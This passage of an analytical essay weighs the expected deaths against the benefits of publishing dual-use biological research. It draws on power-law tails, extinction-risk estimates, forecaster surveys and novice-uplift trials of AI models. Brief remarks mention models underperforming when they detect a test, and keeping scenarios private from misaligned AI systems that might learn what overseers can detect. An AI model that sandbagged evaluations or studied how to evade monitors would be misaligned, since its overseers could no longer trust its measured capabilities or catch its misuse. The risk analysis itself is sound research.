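Nobody has to choose a single exponent. An analyst might think that attacks probably resemble conventional terrorism, with an α of 1.5, but give a 10% chance to the epidemic-like exponent of 0.62. The expected toll is then

0.9 × 3,000 + 0.1 × 690,000 ≈ 72,000

About 96% of this average comes from the fatter-tailed model, which the analyst thinks is probably wrong. The break-even probability falls to 0.07% a year, from 1.7% under the favoured model alone. Reducing the fatter-tailed model's weight to 1% still gives an average of 9,900, more than three times the favoured model's figure. The fatter-tailed model supplies less than half of the average only if its weight is below about one in 230.

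Doubt has this effect because it produces a fat tail of its own. Leaving the cap aside, the analyst's overall probability that an attack kills at least x people is

P(H ≥ x) = 0.9 × (x/1,000)^(−1.5) + 0.1 × (x/1,000)^(−0.62)

The term with the 90% weight is larger at first but shrinks faster, so the other term is larger beyond about 12,000 deaths. At high enough death tolls, the combined distribution has an exponent of 0.62, however small the weight on the model with that exponent. The economist Martin Weitzman proved an extreme version of this result, in which uncertainty about how widely outcomes vary makes the expected loss infinite.

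The same arithmetic applies when attackers differ. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) considers two types of attacker on the financial system: most want money and cause limited losses, while a few want to cause as much damage as possible. If a catastrophic attack has a probability of 1%, the average of the worst 1% of outcomes depends only on the destructive type. This is nearly true by definition, because the theorem assumes that a catastrophic attack is worse than anything the others cause. Profit-seekers generate most of the recorded incidents and have reasons to avoid a catastrophe, so even a very long record understates the worst case. The record of biological attacks could also understate the worst case if most past attackers had limited aims.

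### Sound reasoning or an artefact

One can defend the figure of 72,000 as ordinary good reasoning. Suppose an engineer calculates that a bridge has a one-in-a-million chance of collapse, but there is a 1% chance that the engineer used the wrong strength for the steel, in which case the chance of collapse is one in ten. The overall risk is then about one in a thousand, nearly all of it from the possible mistake. Quoting one in a million would ignore a known source of error. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, made the same argument about extinction from biological weapons. When the best estimate of a risk is extremely low, they reasoned, more uncertainty usually means more risk, because we have less reason to trust that the risk is that low.

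The argument for calling it an artefact is that the bridge's 1% could come from a record of engineers' mistakes, whereas the analyst's 10% has no such basis. Two equally well-informed people could choose 1% and 10% and get averages of 9,900 and 72,000. Corral went further and concluded that calculating the mean of a distribution like this is pointless, since the result describes the chosen model more than the epidemics. He recommended other measures of risk.

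Evidence could reduce some of this doubt. If tolls follow a power law with an α of 1.5, data from ten attacks would typically be enough to cut the weight on an α of 0.62 from 10% to below 1%. But no realistic amount of evidence would show whether the cap is 100 million or 8.2 billion, because the two versions differ mainly in events that make up one attack in 1,350.

Taleb disagrees with Corral about the tail, but he also advised against basing decisions on the expected average when α is below 1. He drew a more cautious conclusion because he thinks nearly all the information about such risks is in the tail. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, addresses a similar worry with a rule that analysts should give figures for the tail only if they have a defensible distribution of losses. Otherwise, they should describe a severe but plausible scenario without giving it a probability,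 list its assumptions, and ask whether the organisation could withstand it.

That is a good rule for a bank or a hospital deciding how much to hold in reserve, but it doesn't help much with a decision to publish. Weighing the 50 lives saved each year against a possible catastrophe requires a probability for the catastrophe. Without one, the rule would forbid every disclosure that could conceivably contribute to a pandemic that kills a billion people.

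The averaging seems sound. Anyone who uses expected value to count small benefits across 5,000 laboratories can't consistently refuse to use it for unlikely models of harm. The weak points are the weights and the cap, and the best protection is to check whether changing them changes the decision. If publishing adds 2% a year to the chance of attack, it causes more expected deaths than it prevents under all three exponents. If it adds 0.001%, it causes at most 7 expected deaths a year, or 11 under the harshest treatment of the cap, and the team should publish. The answer depends on the exponent only between about 0.007% and 1.7%. In that range, arguing about the exponent is more useful than refining the estimate of benefits, because doubling the lives saved only doubles the break-even probability.

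### Three estimates of extinction risk

Millett and Snyder-Beattie faced this problem when they asked whether reducing the risk of human extinction from biological weapons is good value compared with preventing smaller attacks. With no past extinction to learn from, they estimated the probability in three ways.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie took one estimate from an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk. The median answer was a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 0.05% chance that a natural one would. They warned that the answers were probably subjective and unreliable.

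For another estimate, they started from a risk assessment of research on potential pandemic pathogens. It put the yearly chance that an accident in the United States would cause a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to include other countries, which gave 0.016% to 0.8%. Then they assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end in extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, a number they called somewhat arbitrary but thought very conservative.

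The remaining estimate extended a power law. For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, it used an exponent of 0.5, so the chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is (5 billion)^(−0.5), or about 14 in a million. It assumed one attack a year, and that one in ten attacks of that size would lead to extinction, for a yearly risk of 1.4 in a million. For war, it used an exponent of 0.41 and one new war every two years. It assumed that biological weapons would be responsible in a tenth of the very worst wars, and that a tenth of those would lead to extinction, for a yearly risk of about 0.5 in a million.

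| Basis of the estimate | Chance of extinction per century |
|---|---|
| Survey of conference participants | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 50 |
| Research accidents and misuse | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 |
| Power laws for terrorism and war | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 7,000 |

The highest figure is 12,500 times the lowest. Part of that spread comes from combining answers to different questions, since the low end of the survey's range matches the answer about natural pandemics.

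Millett and Snyder-Beattie then estimated the cost of saving a year of life by spending $250 billion over a century on stronger health systems, assuming this would cut the risk of extinction by 1%. They counted future generations, so extinction meant losing about 10^16 years of life, far more than the deaths of everyone now alive would account for. A limit on the number of deaths therefore does not necessarily limit the harm. Saving a year of life cost 13 cents to $5 using the survey, $18 to $50 using the power laws, and $31 to $1,600 using the research estimate. All of these are cheap for a year of life, so the choice of model did not change the verdict.

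The choice of probability estimate hardly mattered when the stakes were almost unlimited, but it decided the verdict once they discounted future benefits by 5% a year, which removes most of the value of distant generations. With the survey's estimate, each year of life saved then cost $1,300 to $52,000, still below the $100,000 that they treated as a reasonable price in rich countries. The cost was $190,000 to $500,000 with the power laws and $330,000 to $16 million with the research estimate, so health care would be a better purchase under either of these.

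### Objections to extending a power law

Millett and Snyder-Beattie themselves called the power-law model "naive". Its exponent for terrorism comes from Clauset and colleagues, who estimated it from only 19 attacks. The model extends this power law from one death to 5 billion, a range of almost ten orders of magnitude.

The calculation's assumption of about one fatal attack a year is also doubtful. In the risk assessment that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used for the rate of attacks, only one of 42 bioterrorism incidents had killed anyone. If the power law applies only to fatal attacks, and these are that rare, the estimate for terrorism falls about fortyfold.

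The philosopher Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, judged that Millett and Snyder-Beattie gave little credible support for any of their estimates, and that power-law estimates of biological extinction risk face "substantial difficulties". Thorstad also pointed out that even the highest published power-law estimate is orders of magnitude below the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100.

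Different distributions fitted to the same data can give very different estimates of extinction risk. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (Grilo 2024) fitted 111 types of distribution to annual conflict deaths in the deadliest tenth of years between 1400 and 2000. The median estimate of the yearly chance of extinction was zero, while the 95th percentile was about 5%. The higher figure is absurd, because at 5% a year humanity would have had almost no chance of surviving those six centuries.

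Grilo then fitted power laws to different portions of the record. A power law fitted to the worst 48% of years implied a yearly extinction risk of about 0.012%, while one fitted to only the 32 worst years implied about 9 in a trillion. The estimates differ because the real tail falls much faster once conflict kills more than about 0.1% of the world's population in a year, and a power law fitted to many milder years doesn't capture that drop. *Can a war cause human extinction? Once again, not on priors* discusses a similar extrapolation by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, whose power law implies that three wars in 10,000 would kill at least 8 billion combatants, roughly the number of people on Earth.

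These results weaken Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate for war more than they weaken a model of contagious disease, because a war can end when the armies are exhausted or their leaders make peace, and neither applies to an infection. Grilo's figure of 9 in a trillion also depends on a single model. Giving the 0.012% estimate a weight of one in a million would raise that figure more than tenfold. The higher estimate may still be wrong, but it's hard to justify so much confidence in any curve fitted to 32 years of rough historical data.

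### Building a distribution for harms that have never happened

Many possible harms from advanced AI don't have even a poor historical record to extrapolate from. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts can't properly assign probabilities to these harms because they haven't yet thought of many of the possible events. It divides catastrophic events into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined. Analysts who use only the first group are prone to what Taleb called the Lucretius problem, the belief that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen.

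Carpenter and colleagues' proposal borrows from terrorism insurance, where the US government gives insurers a detailed description of a hypothetical attack and asks them to estimate their losses. The proposal would do this repeatedly for AI. One group would write a specific account of a catastrophe, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate how often such an event would occur and how much harm it would do. An agency would combine these answers with estimates for past events, publish the result, and commission another scenario, so that each round moves an event from the unimagined group to the imagined one.

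In an invented example, a familiar type of accident happens once a century and kills 2,000 people, while an imagined catastrophe would happen once in 2,000 years and kill a million. The accident contributes 20 expected deaths a year and the catastrophe 500. In the paper's model, analysts who do no systematic speculation still notice some share of the imagined risk. If that share is one-fifth, they count only 100 of the catastrophe's 500 expected deaths and underestimate the yearly total by 400.

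This method has an advantage over a fitted curve because its tail consists of particular events. A critic can say which step in a scenario is implausible, whereas it is hard to argue usefully about whether α is 0.62 or 0.8. A detailed scenario may also reveal a point at which someone could prevent the harm.

The underwriters still have to estimate the hardest number, the average severity of each type of event, which Carpenter and colleagues assume is finite. For a biological attack, this average ranged from 3,000 to 690,000 in the invented example. The paper's model also treats mistakes about severity as random errors that cancel out on average, but with a fat tail, one mistake can be too large for the others to cancel. If nine estimates of the toll are 3,000 and a tenth is 8.2 billion, their average is about 820 million.

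Carpenter and colleagues call a version of this problem "hyperanxiety". An inflated estimate could push the expected loss over the threshold at which a regulator would ban or delay a technology, especially in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute it. Their main protection is to keep the writers and the underwriters apart, so that the underwriters can give a vivid story a very low frequency. This works only if the underwriters' frequency estimates fall fast enough as the imagined harm grows. They warn against assigning an infinite or enormous loss to one imagined event and letting it decide the outcome.

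Insurers would need more than a low average loss. *Dark Speculation* proposes a method but gives no estimates, while *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how a fat tail would affect companies that insure AI systems. Incidents seem to be getting rarer relative to AI use, but the largest possible loss from one incident seems to be rising. An insurer normally becomes safer by selling more policies, because good and bad luck even out. If one loss can exceed everything else in the portfolio, however, each new policy may add more catastrophic exposure than premium income.

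The plan to publish every scenario also creates a problem for biological risks, because a detailed and realistic account of a catastrophe is useful to underwriters for some of the same reasons that it would be useful to an attacker. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledged that malicious actors might learn from the process. They suggested keeping some scenarios private, though their reason was to prevent misaligned AI systems from learning what their overseers were prepared to detect. Keeping scenarios private would make it harder for outsiders to check the estimates.

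## How likely an attack is, and how much information adds to the likelihood

The calculation depends on both the average toll of an attack and Δp, the amount by which a disclosure raises the yearly chance of attack. In the invented example, the choice of harm distribution changed the decision only when Δp was between about 0.007% and 1.7% a year, so an analyst would want to know at least whether a disclosure's Δp falls inside that range.

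### A short record of attacks

Individuals and groups have rarely attacked with biological agents, and their attacks have killed few people. In 1984 a sect in Oregon made 751 people ill and killed nobody. The anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001 killed five. Only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents mentioned earlier killed anyone. The Japanese state killed far more people in its biological attacks on China before and during the Second World War, though estimates vary widely.

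Since 1945, no known deliberate release has killed 1,000 people, but this record only weakly limits how likely such an attack is. If an attack has a yearly chance p, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eighty years without such an attack therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly chance above 3/80, or nearly 4%. That is more than twice the top of the range that matters in the invented example. Ruling out a yearly chance of 1.7% would take about 180 years without an attack, and ruling out 0.007% would take about 43,000.

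The rule also assumes that the chance stayed the same throughout. Far more people now have training in biology than in 1945, and their tools are better, so the early decades are weak evidence about the next decade.

A change in the chance of an attack is even harder to detect. If a disclosure doubled the yearly chance from 0.3% to 0.6%, the chance of no attack in the next 20 years would fall only from 94% to 89%.

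### The dispute over influenza experiments

One of the first public attempts to calculate a risk of this kind concerned accidents, not attacks. In 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza and two coronaviruses more transmissible or more virulent in mammals. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby supported the pause, and in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014) they published an illustrative estimate of how many deaths the influenza work might cause. They noted that others had taken similar approaches, and Klotz and Sylvester had written about the same danger four months earlier in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (2014).

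Lipsitch and Inglesby started from the accident record of high-containment laboratories in the United States, which had reported four staff infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory-year. Models of influenza suggested that an infected worker would have a 5% to 60% chance of starting a global outbreak. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does the work.

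To estimate the death toll, they multiplied a population of 7 billion by the share of people infected in past flu pandemics (24% to 38%) and a fatality rate of 1% to 60%. They reported a result of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths. The lower figure looks like a mistake, because the lowest inputs multiply to about 17 million, and only a toll of roughly that size fits their estimate of 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. Even 2,000 is 40 times the number of lives that the method in the invented example saves each year.

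Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, led one of the teams whose bird flu experiments had started the controversy. Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, objected that historical averages do not account for the precautions in the laboratories that do this work. None of the four recorded infections involved a virus, so he put the rate at fewer than one viral infection per 70,000 person-years, counting people instead of laboratories. He then divided that rate by ten for the stricter containment at Erasmus, multiplied it by 0.35 for vaccination, and divided it by five for prompt antiviral treatment.

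Fouchier also lowered his estimate of the chance that an infected worker would pass the virus on. He assumed that vaccinated and treated people would shed a hundredth as much virus, that quarantine would reduce their contacts a hundredfold, and that the laboratory strains would spread half as well as pandemic flu. For a facility with ten workers, he concluded that an infection would spread to someone else far less than once in 33 billion years.

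| Per full-time worker-year | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a laboratory infection | 1% | under 0.00001% |
| Chance that the infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% |
| Chance of both | 0.05% to 0.6% | 1 in 4 trillion to 1 in 330 billion |

The table uses Lipsitch and Inglesby's alternative accident figure because it allows a comparison per worker. That figure comes from a US government institute that counted hours worked. The two results differ by a factor of 2 billion, the product of a 100,000-fold difference in the chance of infection and a 20,000-fold difference in the chance of spread. Fouchier thought a toll in the hundreds of millions unrealistic but gave no alternative. His probability is so low that even an outbreak that killed 1.4 billion people would imply only about 0.04 expected deaths a year.

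Lipsitch and Inglesby responded in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015). By the rule of three, they argued, zero viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a rate of up to 0.15% a year, only slightly below the 0.2% they had used. They added that laboratories elsewhere had recorded accidental viral infections and that under-reporting is normal.

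They called Fouchier's factors of 10 and 100 arbitrary. They estimated from clinical data that vaccination and treatment together make a patient five to eight times less infectious, but only if someone notices the infection in time and the drugs work against that strain. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff moved dangerous material to other laboratories, believing it was harmless. The original laboratory's precautions could not protect the people who received it.

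These objections seem to refute the figure of 33 billion years. Fouchier multiplied the effects of the safeguards as if they failed independently, but treatment and quarantine both fail if nobody notices the infection. If one infection in 20 goes unnoticed, the two together can't cut the risk by more than a factor of 20, however well they work on the other 19.

Lipsitch and Inglesby also pointed out that the model behind a tiny probability may be wrong. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the true risk is 0.01% a year, that possibility alone contributes a risk of one in 10 million a year, more than 3,000 times Fouchier's figure.

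Their numbers can also be criticized. The top of their range uses the highest value for every input, including a fatality rate based on recorded human cases of bird flu, which may not include mild ones. They acknowledged that the strictest laboratories might be safer than their data suggested, and that a strain that spreads between ferrets might not spread between people.

On this last point, they argued that Fouchier could not lower his estimate of the risk without also lowering his estimate of the benefit. The experiments were supposed to show which wild viruses threaten people. If only a quarter of the laboratory strains were dangerous to humans, the risk would be a quarter as large, but three in four of the warnings based on those strains would be false.

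The dispute did not produce a probability of attack. Lipsitch and Inglesby asked for separate estimates of the risk that someone would steal a strain or recreate it from published work, but gave none. Accident rates are easier to estimate because thousands of laboratories operate every year and some report infections, but nobody can similarly count how often people intend to cause harm.

### Asking forecasters

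One alternative is to ask experts or skilled forecasters. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how various advances in AI would change that chance. The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

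The median expert estimated the baseline annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of experts on a virology troubleshooting test. Superforecasters gave similar answers. At the minimum toll of 100,000, an increase of 1.2 percentage points means 1,200 more expected deaths a year, so such a capability would have to save at least that many lives a year to offset the added risk.

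For a separate question, participants supposed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The median expert then put the risk at 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if companies protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. The experts therefore thought these safeguards would remove most of the added risk, but the 0.4% is a reduction from 1.25%, not from 1.5%.

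Most participants expected AI to reach the virology benchmark after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. Given that result, the experts' answers, taken literally, implied a risk of 1.5%.

Parry, Williams and colleagues later asked 77 people a similar question about 2028 in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median was again 0.3%. The panel was different, and the definition of an outbreak was slightly wider because it included outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. Still, people who say an event would raise their estimate fivefold may not raise it that much when the event happens. The benchmark may also have turned out to mean less than the experts had assumed.

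In the later survey, a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, so even the middle half of the panel covered a 200-fold range. A decision based on expected value requires an average of these forecasts, and the median is a poor substitute. The published quartiles imply that the panel's average was at least 0.32%, but it could be far higher. If the top quarter averaged 5%, for example, the whole panel would average at least 1.3%.

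Parry and colleagues also counted accidental releases as human-caused, so their figures overstate the risk of deliberate attack alone. Small differences in wording can matter more than that. Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts gave more than a 10% chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks within five years, which is over 2% a year and at least seven times the biosecurity median. But that estimate covers cyberattacks and every type of weapon, and a financial loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe even if nobody died.

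Nobody has been able to check any of these forecasts against events. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop of risk modellers, lists this as a key unresolved problem and adds that groups of human experts disagree with one another.

### Building the estimate from parts

Forecasters who give a single number may be combining very different beliefs about attackers, skills and epidemics. Righetti (2025) tried to make those beliefs explicit in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI. The report considers only epidemics started by individuals or very small groups, so it excludes states, larger organisations and agents that do not spread.

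Righetti estimated how many people have relevant training, how many of them could succeed, how many would try in a given year, how often an attempt would start an epidemic, and how many people that epidemic would kill. The estimates drew on case studies, interviews, a forecasting survey, and comparisons with other rare events. Without further advances in AI, the estimated chance of such an epidemic is 0.15% per year, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%.

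Righetti then considered an AI system that would let another 10% of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and would also help with planning. The yearly chance rises to 1.0%, with a range of 0.15% to 13%. The estimate of annual deaths rises from 2,000 to 14,000.

| | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Deaths a year (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti, baseline | 0.15% | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) |
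| Righetti, with the AI system | 1.0% | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Reviewers, baseline | 0.1% | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) |
| Reviewers, with the AI system | 0.6% | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and supplied their own inputs. Their medians are close to Righetti's, but they had read the report first, so the agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be. All these estimates assume that nobody adds further safeguards.

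The AI system multiplies the number of capable people by 11, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic by only seven, mainly because most of the newly capable people are not biologists and Righetti assumed they would be less likely to try. That assumption is probably the weakest part of the model. Righetti used an estimate that about three in 10 million people with doctorates in laboratory biology would attempt an attack in a given year, and lower rates for science graduates and for everyone else. Nobody has seen enough attempts to check any of these rates, and if all of them are ten times too high or too low, so is the estimated chance of an epidemic.

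The central figures in the table also understate the expected deaths. Righetti ran many simulations with different inputs, and 14,000 deaths a year is the median result. The average is well above the median because the range is so lopsided. If the results follow a log-normal distribution with roughly the same 90% range, the average is about four times the median, or nearly 60,000 deaths a year.

The death toll per epidemic has a central value of 2.5 million and a 90% range of 100,000 to 10 million. So 5% of epidemics kill more than 10 million people, and if the tail is as fat as Cirillo and Taleb's, those epidemics account for most of the expected deaths.

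Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, used a simpler version of the same approach to compare the danger thresholds that AI companies have set for their models. Their formula is

Risk = N × P × H

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the expected harm of a success. For cyberattacks, they could attach each term to some kind of data, because people hack computers every day and researchers can test AI models on realistic networks. For biology, they found no usable observations for any of the three. Successful sophisticated attacks are too rare to count, no one has observed the full chance of success, and the harm is hypothetical. They therefore declined to give a number.

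They did conclude that P is the product of an attacker's chances of overcoming each of several obstacles. If there are two obstacles, and the chances of overcoming them are 50% and 1%, P is 0.5%. Information that raises the first chance to 100% doubles P to 1%, but P can't go higher unless the second chance also rises. So even if an AI model does very well on tests of knowledge, a lack of practical skill may still limit an attacker. Anterola and colleagues warned that this protection is less secure than the arithmetic suggests, because there may be more than one way around an obstacle and new tools are reducing the need for practical skill.

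Righetti looked at much the same evidence as Anterola and colleagues, but only Righetti was willing to put a figure on the risk. Anterola and colleagues are right that such figures are structured opinions, which can't be corrected using past attacks. But a company that releases a model, or a journal that publishes a paper, acts as though the added risk is below break-even. Righetti's wide range at least lets others see how wrong that judgement could be.

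### Measuring uplift in the laboratory

Researchers can test one component of Δp by giving volunteers harmless laboratory work and seeing whether an AI model helps them finish it. According to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, o3 was outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities by early 2025. METR explained that such experiments were necessary because no one knew whether a beginner could use answers like these to get results in the laboratory.

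*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025, running without their usual safety filters. After eight weeks, 5.2% of the AI group (four people) and 6.6% of the internet-only group (five people) had completed the core tasks, a difference too small to show whether AI helped.

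Other measures favoured the AI group slightly. Its success rate was higher on four of the five tasks, and its members tended to get further before they failed. In a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, AI multiplied the success rate by an estimated 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, describes these results as a positive trend without a significant advantage on the hardest measure.

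A statistically insignificant result can still be consistent with a large expected harm. If the chance of an epidemic rises in proportion to the success rate of beginners, a 1.4-fold increase would add 0.06 percentage points a year to Righetti's baseline of 0.15%. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that is 1,500 more expected deaths a year. The increase would be about 6,000 at the top of the trial's range, while at the bottom AI would hinder attackers and save nearly 1,000 lives a year. Hong and colleagues would have needed about 1,600 people in each group to detect a 1.4-fold increase reliably, given that only 6.6% of the comparison group succeeded.

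The assumption of proportionality overstates the attacker's gain, at least according to the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed. When the forecasters imagined a future trial in which AI multiplied the success rate by five, their median estimate of outbreak risk rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. Laboratory skill is only one of several things an attacker needs.

The same people had expected much more from the 2025 models. Their median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters' were the most accurate, at 8% and 16%. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved closer together, though by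 then the forecasters had seen one another's estimates as well as the trial results.

The models used in the trial are already out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026), a study of the trial's transcripts by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, reports that the models often gave participants wrong advice and that models from 2026 give better advice on the same problems. Bad advice therefore held participants back as well as their lack of practical skill, and a repeat with current models could turn out differently. After the trial, however, the forecasters' median prediction was that only 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat.

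Smaller trials have not settled the question. Anterola and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic in which participants using one of its models in 2025 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and participants using a later model scored 1.97 times as high. Anthropic judged the next model slightly less helpful. The samples were small, the results came without error ranges, and a model may perform below its ability when it detects a test. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, reviews how far measurements like these are from an estimate of actual danger.

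An experiment of this kind is impractical for measuring the risk added by a single publication. Suppose Righetti's baseline and central toll are right, so that small groups cause 3,750 expected deaths a year. The hypothetical method that saves 50 lives a year would then cause as many expected deaths as it prevents if it raised the annual risk of such an attack from 0.15% to 0.152%, a relative increase of 1.3%. If the risk again rises in proportion to beginners' success, a trial would need more than a million beginners in each group to detect so small an improvement.

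## When defensive gains can offset the tail

The hypothetical publication saves 50 lives a year whether the average attack kills 3,000 people or 690,000. This gain is fixed because it comes from everyday medicine, so a large enough average toll will always outweigh it. Other knowledge could reduce deaths by some percentage in every epidemic. A faster way to design vaccines might save a few dozen lives in a small outbreak and hundreds of thousands in a pandemic. A fatter tail therefore raises the expected benefit of a proportional defence like this, as well as the expected harm from an attack.

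Baum and Wilson (2013), in *The Ethics of Global Catastrophic Risk from Dual-Use Bioengineering*, separated the ordinary benefits of bioengineering, such as insulin and higher crop yields, from its effects on the risk of a global catastrophe, and argued that the effects on catastrophic risk should weigh heavily. Those effects can be good as well as bad, since bioengineering might reduce other catastrophic risks, such as climate change. A proportional defence has both ordinary benefits and effects on catastrophic risk, because it works in ordinary epidemics and in catastrophic ones.

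### How the average toll cancels out

Let λ be the yearly chance of a natural epidemic and f the fraction of deaths that the defence prevents in each one. Suppose that natural epidemics and attacks have the same harm distribution, so that both kill E[H] people on average. The defence then saves f × λ × E[H] lives a year in expectation, and the disclosure causes Δp × E[H] deaths. These are equal when

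f × λ = Δp

The average toll cancels out, so the break-even point doesn't depend on the tail exponent or the size of the cap on the largest possible toll. If λ is 2% and f is 0.5%, the disclosure breaks even at an added 0.01% a year, or one extra attack in 10,000 years. There does have to be a cap, because without one a very fat tail would make both sides infinite and the comparison meaningless.

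A publication may offer both kinds of benefit. Its break-even probability is then

B / E[H] + f × λ

where B is the fixed number of lives saved each year. The first term shrinks towards zero as the tail gets fatter, while the second stays put. The table applies this to the three average tolls from the earlier example, for tail exponents of 1.5, 1 and 0.62.

| Average toll | Lives the 0.5% defence saves a year | Break-even, 50 lives only | Break-even, defence only | Break-even, both |
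|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 1.7% | 0.01% | 1.7% |
| 16,000 | 1.6 | 0.3% | 0.01% | 0.32% |
| 690,000 | 69 | 0.007% | 0.01% | 0.017% |

In the top row, the defence saves only about one life every three years, so the case for publishing rests on the fixed gain of 50 lives. In the bottom row, the defence matters more than the fixed gain. Someone who believes the tail is fat should therefore focus mainly on what a publication would do in a pandemic, which matters little if the tail is thin.

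λ and Δp must count events above the same minimum size. A λ of 2% is about right for severe pandemics. Glennerster, Che and colleagues, in *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, cite a forecast that one at least as bad as COVID-19 will occur at least once every 50 years. Smaller epidemics are more frequent. The model in Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, implies a yearly chance of about 13% for an epidemic that kills at least 8,000 people a year. With that λ, the same 0.5% defence would offset a Δp of 0.07% a year, but Δp would then have to include every attack of at least that size.

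### When attacks and natural epidemics differ

The cancellation depends on attacks and natural epidemics being equally deadly on average. If the average attack is k times as deadly as the average natural epidemic, the disclosure breaks even when Δp equals f × λ / k. If k is 10, a defence that prevents 0.5% of deaths offsets a Δp of only 0.001% a year. To offset a Δp of 0.01% a year, it would have to prevent 5% of deaths.

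Nobody knows k, and past attacks help little in estimating it. Δp counts only attacks that cause mass casualties, and the typical attack kills no one, according to Williams, Lewis and colleagues in *Biosafety and Biosecurity*.

One can avoid λ and k by starting from average annual deaths in natural epidemics. In Madhav and colleagues' simulations, respiratory pandemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year, so a defence that cut those deaths by 0.5% would save 12,500 lives a year. Righetti's model of attacks by individuals and small groups has a central toll of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic. At that toll, the defence would offset an added 0.5% annual chance of such an epidemic, 50 times the figure in the invented example. If the average toll were 25 million, it would offset an added 0.05% chance. Using an older forecast of 720,000 deaths a year, which covers only influenza, would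 reduce both of these offsets by about 70%.

These comparisons are probably too favourable to disclosure. The figure of 2.5 million deaths a year is an average that includes the simulation's rare, enormous pandemics, whereas Righetti's toll is a central value that excludes most of the tail.

The fraction f may also change with the size of the epidemic, in which case the average toll no longer cancels. Suppose the defence prevents 0.5% of deaths in epidemics that kill up to 100 million people but does nothing in larger ones, perhaps because hospitals and factories have stopped working. With a tail exponent of 1.5, this hardly matters. With an exponent of 0.62, the larger epidemics account for about four-fifths of expected deaths, so the defence prevents only 0.09% of the total, and the break-even probability falls from 0.01% to 0.002% a year.

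A further possibility is that the defence works against natural agents but not engineered ones. Natural selection can produce a strain that escapes a vaccine, but an attacker can look for an agent that the vaccine doesn't cover. So far the calculation has counted only lives saved in natural epidemics. If the defence works equally well against attacks, and attacks would occur with a yearly chance p anyway, the balance becomes

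f × (λ + p) = (1 − f) × Δp

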